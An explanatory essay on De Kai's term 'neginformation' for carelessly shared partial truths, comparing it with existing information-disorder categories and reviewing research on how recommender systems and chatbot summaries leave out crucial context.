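# Neginformation: De Kai on AI and misleading partial truths

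## Where the term comes from and what it means

Neginformation is the computer scientist De Kai's word for partial truths that mislead and that ordinary people spread carelessly, without meaning harm. These are statements, images or clips that are accurate but leave out crucial context, meaning context that would change what a reasonable person concludes. De Kai set out the idea in *Raising AI*, a book for general readers which the MIT Press published in June 2025, and in related talks and interviews. He thinks neginformation damages democracies more than lies or deliberate propaganda do, and he puts much of the blame on AI.

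De Kai has two kinds of software in mind. Recommender systems predict what each user will respond to and rank posts, videos or search results accordingly. Generative AI, such as chatbots, learns patterns from a vast amount of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. Both determine what people do not see as well as what they do, so in Chapter 13 of *Raising AI* De Kai calls them "algorithmic censors". He does not intend the label as a moral judgment.

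### From translation to alarm

De Kai, whose surname is Wu, uses only his given name professionally, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for 'parenting' AI*. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 1992, its founding year. He still holds a chair there and also has a research post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley.

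De Kai's interest in translation grew out of his move to Hong Kong. He told the Secure Talk Podcast that when he arrived in what was then a British territory, a small English-speaking class and a large Chinese-speaking public could barely understand each other. He thought translation software might help prevent the kind of misunderstanding that ends in conflict. In 1995 he launched what HKUST describes as the world's first public translation service on the web. His program learned to translate between Chinese and English from years of bilingual transcripts of the Hong Kong Legislative Council, whereas most AI researchers in the 1980s, when he was a student, were still writing rules by hand. The university calls the service a predecessor of Google Translate, and De Kai goes further, saying his work "spawned" it. In 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body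 for research on language and computers, made him one of its first 17 fellows.

De Kai became alarmed about ten years ago. In *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy*, a talk at TEDxKlagenfurt, De Kai (2025) recalled seeing much the same machine learning used in social media, search engines and recommendations, where he thought it was doing the opposite of translation by keeping groups from understanding one another. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the building of the first atomic bomb. The comparison is partly personal, since he is a theoretical physicist's son who spent much of his childhood around Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. He does not regret the techniques themselves, and told the podcast that the trouble lies in how companies deploy them. He describes the polarizing effect as something he saw happen and gives no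 figures for it.

In March 2019 he had a brief chance to make his case inside the industry. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google executive Kent Walker (2019) named him as one of eight outsiders who would advise the company on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Within a week, a group of Google employees had published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

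De Kai (2025) opens *Raising AI* with this episode, which he reads as a case of AI-driven media amplifying fear on every side. His thesis is that AI systems learn from people roughly as children do, by watching and imitating, so the public has to act as their parents and set a decent example. "We are the training data," he writes. He counts 800 billion "artificial children" by multiplying eight billion people by about a hundred AI systems each, including the software behind YouTube, Netflix and Google. His argument does not depend on this rough figure, but it does depend on recommender systems learning from what their users respond to. A careless share puts a misleading post in front of other people and gives the ranking software one more signal to show similar posts.

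### The three types that already had names

De Kai wants to amend the vocabulary of Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, whose 2017 report made "information disorder" the usual umbrella term. Many people working on the problem wanted a replacement for "fake news", which had quickly become a label for anything the speaker disagreed with. *Raising AI, Chapter 12* (2025) reproduces Wardle and Derakhshan's scheme of three types.

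Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, as when a reader takes satire seriously and passes it on. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm, such as a fabricated video. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public; Wardle and Derakhshan's example is revenge porn.

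They drew the scheme as two overlapping circles, one for falseness and one for intent to harm. Misinformation is in the first circle only, malinformation in the second only, and disinformation in the overlap. De Kai finds the same three types used by the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the US National Institutes of Health, and in many infographics.

In the talk, De Kai attributes the lack of a fourth term to the "rule of threes", a tendency to find things more credible when they come in threes. He may be right, but the drawing also provides a simpler explanation. Two overlapping circles have exactly three regions inside them. The fourth region is everything outside the circles, which is information that is not false and that nobody is sharing to do harm. On the face of it, nothing is wrong with such information, so there is no reason to name it.

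### The two-by-two grid

De Kai argues that much of what lies outside the circles is still misleading. He draws attention to it in three ways.

De Kai considers only information that misleads, and he classifies it along two axes. The horizontal axis separates what bad actors spread maliciously from what "decent ordinary folk" pass on negligently. The vertical axis separates outright falsehoods from partial truths that selectively omit crucial context. The axes are independent, since a malicious person can use a true clip and a well-meaning one can repeat a lie. This makes four combinations, which a grid displays better than circles do.

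| | Negligence | Malice |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright falsehood** | Misinformation | Disinformation |
| **Partial truth that omits crucial context** | Neginformation | Malinformation |

Three of the table's four cells use existing terms, and the fourth uses De Kai's. The terms fit slightly less neatly than they appear to in the table, because he changed both of the original distinctions.

Wardle and Derakhshan divided false information from genuine information. De Kai divides falsehoods from partial truths, a narrower category than genuine information, so malinformation has to cover less in his scheme. Revenge porn doesn't fit naturally among types of misleading information, because it can harm someone through exposure without omitting anything or misleading anyone. Deliberately changing the context, date or time of genuine content, which Wardle and Derakhshan also list under malinformation,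 does fit. The definition De Kai quotes in the book is about moving private information into the public sphere, but in his talk he quietly adjusts it to match his scheme, saying that malinformation works "often by selectively omitting crucial context".

The distinction based on intent also changes. For Wardle and Derakhshan, it was enough that the sharer meant no harm. Negligence is a stronger charge because it implies the sharer should have taken more care.

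De Kai's book, as quoted in the 2026 review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, defines neginformation as partial truths that leave out crucial context and that "decent ordinary folk" spread through negligence. Elsewhere in the book, he uses the word for the crucial context that algorithms have hidden, so that it refers to the missing information instead of the misleading remainder, and AI becomes part of the definition. At a later talk, covered in Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to 'Parent' Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*, he spoke of "misleading facts" that manipulate people "through what's left unsaid". That description would cover deliberate propaganda as well as careless sharing. Only the first definition, which specifies negligent sharing by ordinary people, distinguishes neginformation from malinformation, and it is the one that matches the grid.

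In his preface, De Kai complains that the BBC described Google's council as an independent oversight board, when it had no oversight powers and was not independent, since Google had set it up. If he is right, the description was misinformation, because it was false and presumably not meant to harm anyone.

The second case comes from De Kai's own writing. The reviewer criticizes him for writing, without a citation, that the heads of big technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, have "begged for regulation". Zuckerberg did co-sign an open letter about European data rules, but according to the reviewer, the letter asked for streamlined rules that would make it easier for Meta to train AI on its users' data. Someone who learned that would think differently about the claim that he begged for regulation, so this half of the passage is a fair example of neginformation.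 The reviewer objects that Bezos has publicly opposed regulation and offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules. The reviewer counts the whole passage as neginformation, but if that objection is sound, the half about Bezos is an unsupported falsehood and belongs in the row above.

### The beating video and Uncle Mike

De Kai opens the TEDx talk with his main illustration, a hypothetical video that someone comes across while scrolling through a feed. It shows a dozen people viciously beating and kicking two others, and most viewers recoil and side with the two. But the video leaves out the preceding 20 seconds of the recording, in which the two fired guns at an unarmed crowd that was trying, without success, to hide.

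Every frame of the short version is genuine, and a fact-checker would have to confirm that the beating took place. But the viewer wrongly infers that the two on the ground are innocent victims. The missing 20 seconds are crucial context because they change that conclusion, even for a viewer who still thinks the crowd went too far.

De Kai then asks the audience to imagine that the two with the guns come from a group they sympathize with, and after that from a group they dislike. In the first case, he suggests, people catch themselves looking for some earlier reason that would excuse the shooting. In the second, they look for further grounds to condemn it. He connects this with the fundamental attribution error, which he describes as the reflex of attributing another group's bad behaviour to their being bad people. When part of the record is missing, he argues, viewers can fill in whatever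 suits their loyalties. This is an exercise in introspection, and De Kai reports no experiment that used the scene, but it explains why he thinks an omission can influence people in a way that a crude fake may not.

The video illustrates the partial truth. De Kai illustrates the negligence with "Uncle Mike", a relative who constantly reshares misleading things. Mike fails to check for the crucial context, which De Kai insists is "negligence, not malice". If Mike sent the short clip to the family, he would not be lying or wishing anyone harm, but everyone who trusts him would get the wrong idea of who attacked whom.

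Whoever trimmed the clip may have known what effect the cut would have. If so, the clip was malinformation when that person shared it and neginformation when Mike did, even though the file was the same. The grid therefore classifies acts of sharing more than content, and a video can move from one cell to another depending on who shares it.

De Kai argues that the fourth cell, neginformation, matters in practice because existing defences miss it. Fact-checkers ask whether a claim is true, which can catch misinformation and disinformation. Other groups, among which he mentions the Stanford Internet Observatory, concentrate on whether the people behind a message are bad actors, which can catch disinformation and malinformation. Neither approach catches neginformation. If a platform lowers the ranking of falsehoods, partial truths keep their place because they are "still true". If it lowers the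 ranking of posts from bad actors, Uncle Mike's posts are unaffected because he is not a bad actor.

De Kai blames this blind spot on two biases among researchers. One is reactive devaluation, the tendency to dismiss an idea because it comes from an adversary, which he thinks makes them too interested in who is speaking. The other is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which makes lying seem worse than leaving something out. He may be right, but the difficulty of finding missing context is probably enough to explain the blind spot. A fact-checker checking a claim needs to know whether it is true, while someone looking for missing context has to know what else happened and decide which parts of it matter. De Kai himself calls context omission the hardest challenge in the area.

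De Kai also says that far more partial truths than outright falsehoods circulate online, and that there are far more Uncle Mikes than liars or bad actors. The second claim is easy to believe. He gives no count for the first, and one would be hard to make because it would require a rule for deciding when a true statement leaves out too much.

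## What counts as neginformation, and whether it misleads more than lies do

Whether neginformation outnumbers lies depends on which of De Kai's three definitions one uses. The definition in Chapter 12 of *Raising AI* requires negligence, so the short clip of the beating is neginformation when Uncle Mike forwards it. In Chapter 13, the neginformation is the missing 20 seconds, and only if software hid them. The term doesn't apply if the person who filmed the fight trimmed the footage before uploading it. Under the definition in his Georgetown talk, the clip is neginformation whoever posts it, even a government propagandist.

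Dropping negligence from the definition would extend it to slanted advertising, campaign leaflets and state television. It would also change which remedies might work. Showing people the rest of a clip may stop those who forward it carelessly, but it is less likely to stop propagandists, who have usually seen the rest already.

### When missing context is crucial

Every statement leaves something out. A video of a fight omits the weather, the street name and everything that happened the day before, but nobody would call it misleading for that. The definition of neginformation therefore needs some way to distinguish crucial context from other context.

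One reasonable test is how far the missing information would move someone who weighed it properly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, allows a rough calculation. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that the short clip leaves a viewer 80% sure that the two people on the ground are innocent, meaning that they did nothing to provoke the attack. Footage of them firing at an unarmed crowd would be very unlikely if they were innocent (say 1%) and very likely if they were not (say 90%). After seeing it, the viewer should believe in their innocence with a probability of

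(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.008 / 0.188 ≈ 4%.

The viewer's estimate changes so much because the ratio between the two likelihoods is 90 to 1. The colour of the pair's shoes would be equally likely either way, so learning it would leave the viewer at 80%. Footage of the two shouting insults might be twice as likely if they were not innocent, and would bring the viewer down to 67%. The formula gives the size of the change, but someone still has to decide how big a change must be for the information to count as crucial.

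The answer also depends on what the viewer already believed. Someone who was 99% sure of the pair's innocence would be about 52% sure after seeing the same footage, so the definition has to refer to a reasonable person rather than whoever is watching.

A more awkward problem is that the added context may itself be incomplete. Suppose a still earlier minute showed the crowd breaking into the pair's home, and that this was 20 times more likely if the pair were innocent than if they were guilty. Belief in their innocence would rise again, from 4% to about 47%. The longer video that exposed the short one would then be a partial truth too, and a well-meaning person who posted it as a correction would be spreading neginformation.

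Researchers who label real material use similar tests. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, had language models interpret a news story twice, once from the headline and picture and once from the full article. They counted an omission as misleading if it changed the apparent nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone. Human annotators agreed with more than 94% of the resulting labels, but the researchers had already discarded every case on which two models disagreed, so this agreement covers only the clear cases. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, measures the gap between what a message encourages readers to conclude and what the evidence supports. The fact-checking model in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) separates distortions central to the understanding a claim creates from immaterial slips.

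All of these tests require someone's judgement. In First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*, Claire Wardle recalls that when an engineer at a big technology company asked her to define "misleading", she answered, "Well, you just know, don't you?"

### Cases that strain the definition

A campaigner who has watched the whole video might post only the beating to win sympathy for a cause. This isn't negligence, because the campaigner chose what to leave out. But in his talk De Kai describes malinformation as something people share to cause harm, and the campaigner would say the aim was to prevent harm. His grid has no column for people who knowingly mislead for reasons they think are good. They fit best under malice, if malice means intent to mislead rather than ill will. Yi avoids the difficulty by labelling messages as informative, persuasive or distortive, which doesn't require judging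 the sender's character.

Suppose instead that a recommender system shows the short clip to a million people because the clip holds their attention, and shows the long version to almost nobody. The system has no intent, and it isn't "decent ordinary folk". The Chapter 13 wording covers this case, but the Chapter 12 wording doesn't unless a person carelessly shared the clip first. In his talk, De Kai confuses the issue by describing AIs that "decide" to propagate neginformation and do so "unconsciously". Negligence requires a person or company that should have taken more care. It seems clearer to say that the system spreads a partial truth and that any negligence belongs to the people who built it, run it or feed it.

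*New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on chatbot errors, also distinguishes AI output from human mistakes, because the software neither understands accuracy nor intends to deceive. Its working definition of misinformation is content that contradicts the best available evidence. The short clip would not count as misinformation under that definition, since it contradicts nothing.

De Kai's own sentence about Zuckerberg and Bezos begging for regulation suggests that we can tell a partial truth from a falsehood by adding the missing information and checking whether the original statement still holds. The claim about Zuckerberg partly holds because he did ask for changes to the rules, but the claim about Bezos does not if the reviewer is right about him. The case also shows that a professor with a publisher, not just an Uncle Mike, can be careless in this way.

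### The names it already had

Several names already existed for things very like neginformation, although De Kai told his TEDx audience that it "didn't even have a name" before his book and recent talks. "Half-truth" is ordinary English, and psychologists use "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. Fact-checkers working with Facebook have had a "missing context" label. In February 2017, First Draft published a list of seven types of misleading material, including "misleading content" and "false context". *Truthful Misinformation*, a post by the philosophers Levy and Harris on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, added another term.

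| Term | What it covers | The sharer's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Half-truth | A statement that is true only in part or leaves out something important | Unspecified |
| Paltering | True statements that create a false impression | Intends to mislead |
| "Missing context" | Content that may mislead without further information | Unspecified |
| Misleading content | Selective quotes, statistics or cropping that frame an issue | Often trying to support a point |
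| False context | Genuine material with a false account of its circumstances | May or may not know |
| Truthful misinformation | Accurate reports that are likely to produce false beliefs | Unspecified |
| Neginformation (Chapter 12) | A partial truth that omits crucial context | Careless, without malice |

Levy and Harris set aside quotations taken out of context, a distinction De Kai's term does not make. For example, some reports that Donald Trump had predicted a "bloodbath" left out that he was talking about the car industry. Levy and Harris argue that context changes meaning, so such a report may not be truthful at all. De Kai's trimmed video might well be untruthful for the same reason.

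They are more interested in clips that are accurate and complete, such as one of a left-wing activist saying something anti-Semitic. These clips spread because they are outrageous, and viewers come to overestimate how common such people are. More footage wouldn't help, because the missing context is a statistic about everybody else. No single sharer has obviously been careless. The false belief comes from the mixture of clips in the feed, so this fits the Chapter 13 wording better than it fits the Uncle Mike case.

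The closest precedent for De Kai's fourth cell is a photograph that First Draft discusses. In the summer of 2018, someone posted a genuine picture of a child in a cage, which was retweeted more than 20,000 times. The person who posted it hadn't realized that it came from a staged protest against immigration policy outside Dallas City Hall. First Draft classes this as misinformation, a term it applies when the sharer doesn't realize that something is "false or misleading". The older scheme could therefore cover a real image shared innocently, even though its basic definition referred to false information.

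In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, Wardle (2023) later called that scheme "overly simple" and said she no longer found it useful. She also wrote that most of what people called fake news was genuine content used out of context, which is close to the main complaint De Kai made in his book two years later. De Kai is right that none of the earlier terms singles out the negligent spread of partial truths. Neginformation is therefore a new word for a particular combination, but people had already described the phenomenon and named most of it.

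### The argument about democracy

De Kai concludes that neginformation is "by far the most existentially dangerous" form of information disorder in democracies. He claims that partial truths are numerous, that many people share them carelessly and that existing defences are weak. He also argues that partial truths are more believable because they have "the ring of truth", while falsehoods often sound too extreme or contradict what people know.

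The argument's claims about number and believability concern all partial truths, including a propagandist's, but its claims about ordinary sharers and weak defences concern careless sharing. If professionals produce most of the partial truths that change minds, we can learn little from their total volume about the danger from neginformation in the Chapter 12 sense. The number of people sharing is also a poor guide to reach, since one television channel can have a bigger audience than thousands of ordinary sharers like Uncle Mike.

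Recent work supports part of the claim about volume. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They found manipulation of information in 33.6% of the claims, far more often than fabrication. But hiding information, the category closest to De Kai's concern, was also much rarer than manipulation.

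Yi's smaller dataset lists the main misleading mechanism for each of 2,052 messages that had attracted fact-checkers' attention. Omission accounts for 17.6% and real material in the wrong context for 11.2%, or about 29% together. Fabrication, exaggeration and misattribution, which are mostly ways of saying something untrue, account for about 46%. The remaining quarter are unsupported inferences, where the stated facts may be accurate but the conclusion doesn't follow. Partial truths make up about 54% of the messages if these inferences are included, but only 29% if the inferences are counted as falsehoods.

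The Sandy Hook school shooting shows why that choice is difficult. *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even conspiracy sites mostly arrange true facts misleadingly and seldom invent them. One of its examples is an Infowars article suggesting nobody had died at Sandy Hook. The article cited a real FBI report that listed no murders in the town that year, but the report relied on figures from local police, and the state police had handled the shooting. The essay counts this as a true fact without its context. That fairly describes the evidence, but the article's conclusion was false and does not follow once the context is restored.

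Both datasets also start with claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, so they leave out partial truths that nobody thought to question. The datasets may therefore understate De Kai's case, but they can't establish it.

### Whether partial truths persuade more than lies

De Kai says that leaving out crucial context misleads even more than outright lying does. In the most direct test, *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (2025), Allen, Tohidi and colleagues used language models to write articles that were favourable or unfavourable to their subject and relied on selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. In a randomized experiment, selected facts from mainstream reporting affected readers' feelings and opinions as much as lies did, and both effects were large. This supports a weaker version of De Kai's claim, that people can mislead just as well without lying.

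Other experiments compare truth with falsehood more generally, and their results conflict. In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with people and language models, with a total of 4,607 participants according to *Truth Wins*, an earlier version of the paper. Messages that their writers meant to be true were more persuasive than messages meant to be false, and participants were more likely to share them. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) conclude that people are wrong to believe truth is more persuasive. Neither result settles how well partial truths do, because a message intended to be true may be perfectly balanced.

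People also sometimes doubt accurate statements. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 social media posts that users had publicly doubted and found that 51.4% of them were accurate.

De Kai's best support comes from a study that measured both how persuasive content was and how many people saw it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and weighted each prediction by how many people had seen the link.

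Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they got only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per US Facebook user, 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged stories, according to the health news service CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

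The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged stories. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline strongly suggested that the vaccine was to blame. To judge it fairly, a reader would also need to know roughly how many newly vaccinated people would have died within two weeks anyway.

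The evidence goes against De Kai on how misleading each item is but supports him on total effect, at least for vaccines on Facebook in those three months. However, the researchers measured only what people intended to do, and they predicted the effect of most links instead of testing it. "Unflagged" is also a rough stand-in for "true but misleading", since it can include false stories that fact-checkers never reached and fair reports of real side effects. And professional journalists wrote the headline about the doctor and left out the crucial information, though users may have helped spread it.

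### Careless sharers and missed warnings

There is decent evidence that ordinary people share things carelessly. Li and colleagues cite research finding that users share more than 75% of links without clicking on them, passing on a headline without the article that might correct it. Ndiaye (2026) tested a more deliberate kind of selection by letting 1,200 American adults send verified immigration statistics to people who held inaccurate beliefs. Participants did so more than 80% of the time, but were about 8 percentage points more likely to send a figure that suited their own politics. That bias is real but modest compared with their general willingness to share accurate facts. It is also hard to call negligence, since the participants knew which figure they were withholding.

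Politicians and candidates were the source of 43.9% of the 2,216 messages in Yi's full dataset, and annotators judged that 63.4% of the messages were intended to distort. Those messages belong in the malice column of De Kai's grid. But the labels describe the original messages, not the people who forwarded them, so they don't show how much careless sharing followed.

The claim that existing defences miss partial truths is only partly right, because fact-checkers do catch some, though the most consequential ones may still get past them. Yi found 361 cases of omission in material that fact-checkers had already investigated, and a "missing context" label would be pointless if fact-checkers looked only for outright falsehoods. But First Draft warned that genuine material in a misleading frame is harder for automated systems to catch and is sometimes ineligible for fact-checking. The doctor's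 story, the biggest of them all, went unflagged.

### How large the threat is

Some researchers and commentators think the subject is overblown. In *New research highlights the misinformation about misinformation research*, Kara-Yakoubian (2023) reported on a paper that listed six misconceptions in the field and described misinformation as a minuscule part of what people consume. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* likewise argues that meaningful misinformation is a small share of online content, concentrated among people already inclined to believe it.

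De Kai can accept much of this. Partial truths are no less worrying if falsehoods are rare, and the 0.3% figure from Facebook is part of the reason to take unflagged material seriously. The Cato Institute's other complaint is harder for him. It objects that people often use "misinformation" for claims that are not objectively false but that someone subjectively considers misleading. A looser test for crucial context would count more material as neginformation, whether or not anyone is worse informed. A large volume is only worrying if the test is strict enough that the missing context in each item would have changed a reasonable person's mind.

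The conclusion about democracy also needs a comparison that none of these studies makes. Allen, Watts and Rand measured vaccination intentions, and Allen, Tohidi and colleagues measured readers' feelings and opinions after they read an article. To show that neginformation is the greatest danger to democratic decisions, researchers would have to estimate its effect on those decisions and compare it with the effect of deliberate propaganda. They would also have to count a partial truth from a campaign office separately from the same partial truth forwarded by a relative.

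## How AI systems leave out context

People made most of the omissions described so far. Someone trimmed the video of the beating, and journalists wrote the headline about the doctor. De Kai argues that software now hides far more from us than any editor could, even when nobody has cut anything. Here he uses "neginformation" in its Chapter 13 sense of crucial context that algorithms have hidden.

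### Algorithmic censors

De Kai points out that people add billions of items to the internet every day, including news articles, videos, songs and products. A recommender system narrows these to a set of candidates, predicts how a particular user will respond to each one, and shows those with the highest scores. The user might see 50 or 100 items a day. On X, formerly Twitter, each load of the "For You" feed brings 35 posts, including five adverts, according to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Users don't see a list of the rejected posts, so they can't tell whether the system left out spam or the rest of a story.

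De Kai objects to what AI systems select for when they filter information. He accepts filtering itself, since nobody could sort through the internet by hand. He describes the systems' behaviour as "attention-seeking" and "conforming", as if he were diagnosing a person, but both result from how companies train the software.

A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so its engineers train the system to favour whatever holds attention, and controversy often does. This is the attention-seeking. The engineers also want users to dismiss fewer of the items they see. People tend to dismiss things they disagree with, so the system learns to show them views like their own. This is the conforming, and De Kai likens it to courtesy bias, the human tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A much simplified score for each item might be

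score = P(user engages) − w × P(user dismisses)

where P is a predicted probability and w is the weight given to dismissals. Neither term measures whether the item is complete. If the short clip of the beating gets more reactions and fewer dismissals than the full video, it ranks higher, and nobody at the company has to want that result.

De Kai illustrates this with two real people. Caleb watched YouTube videos that drew him into Infowars and the QAnon conspiracy theory, and he needed five years and the help of deradicalization workers to get out. Organizations such as Infowars hired Caolan Robertson, a young British video maker, to make videos that would attract people like Caleb. Robertson found that YouTube's software promoted controversial videos over duller, more balanced ones, so he made controversial ones. Both men now speak out against what De Kai calls algorithmic radicalization.

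The story shows how someone can exploit a ranking objective, but Robertson's employers acted knowingly, so their videos belong in the malice column of De Kai's grid. One case also can't show how often YouTube leads people to extremes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes conflicting audits. One found a filter bubble (a feed of like-minded material) that was strongest for right-leaning users. In another, Ledwich and Zaitsev examined 800 political channels and found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels over radical ones.

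### How true reports can add up to a false picture

A feed can mislead someone without containing anything false. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether a new policing policy has reduced crime, and gives it a 50% chance. Ten true and independent reports exist, five pointing each way, and each would shift the odds by 2 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by the effect of each report. Reading all ten gives

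1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1

so the odds are still even and the reader is still at 50%. If the feed shows only the five favourable reports, the odds become 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the reader's belief rises to 32/33, about 97%. Even four favourable reports and one unfavourable one would give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

Every report would pass a fact-check and the reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader wrongly treats the five reports as a fair sample. A reader who knew that the system would have found five favourable reports whether or not the policy worked would learn nothing from them about the policy, and should stay at 50%. This is why it matters to De Kai that the filtering is invisible. A real feed should have a weaker effect, because reports often repeat one another and people also hear about the news in other ways.

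### What happens when researchers change the feed

Some experiments have found almost no effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's ranking algorithm and found no measurable change in users' political attitudes, according to Bocconi University. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites experiments on YouTube in which Liu and colleagues found "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations.

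A later experiment on X suggests why turning an algorithm off might do so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

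Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following after switching it off. The Facebook experiment may therefore have missed a change that happened before it began.

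This is good evidence that ranking can change political opinions, although the shifts were small and the researchers found no effect on which party people said they supported. It only partly fits De Kai's account. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia. Average opinion moved in one direction, whereas a feed that only conformed to users' views would have reinforced whatever each user already thought.

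Two other teams used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds before they appeared on screen. On X, moving posts that expressed hostility towards the other party up or down the feed changed affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than towards the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The rankers reduced polarization without reducing engagement.

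All of these experiments measured opinions, feelings or behaviour, not whether users had missed information that would have changed a reasonable person's mind. They therefore show that selection matters, but not how much of its effect comes from neginformation.

### Generative censors

De Kai calls chatbots and other generative AI "generative censors" because he sees their output as a summary that remixes a tiny part of the training data and leaves out the rest. This description is loose, because training turns documents into numerical settings, and a language model uses those settings to predict one word after another rather than selecting from the documents. The description is nearly literal when a chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on a few of the pages it finds, as many now do.

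Context can go missing because the search didn't find it, the answer left it out, or the training material never included it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that scientists underreport studies that find no effect, so a chatbot relying on published papers may give a lopsided account even if it summarizes them perfectly.

De Kai thinks chatbots are more insidious than older systems because they write so fluently. A page of search results at least shows that there are other sources to read, whereas a chatbot's answer looks complete. Research cited in *New sources of inaccuracy?* supports him. It found that users base their trust on fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlook accuracy. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. AI summaries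 already have a large audience. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) found that an average of 20% of people across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, provides the most direct measurement of missing context. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and graded 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers: 31% had poor sourcing, 20% were inaccurate, and 14% lacked context, which is the problem relevant to De Kai's argument. Copilot lacked context most often, in 23% of its answers, probably because it gave the shortest ones. The rate for the others was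 around 10%.

In one example, ChatGPT was asked whether climate change was getting better and answered that it had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would put the share at 11%, when it was 86% of the events investigated. The word "analyzed" made the answer technically false, but both numbers came from the source. In another case, Copilot drew on a Czech radio debate about Chinese exports and gave only one of the two opposing views. The accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists missing facts and missing viewpoints as separate kinds of failure.

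The graders worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots were summarizing, so they may have been strict. They also didn't grade any short articles by human journalists for comparison. At the BBC, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared language models with people. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether each one broadened the original conclusion. In one of the originals, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out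 the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

Three of the newer models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds. But summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broad their conclusions were, so language models don't have to overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as a broader claim, though it would seldom change a reasonable reader's mind, and they didn't count omissions that left the conclusion no broader, such as a missing side effect. Their percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how often these summaries left out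 anything crucial.

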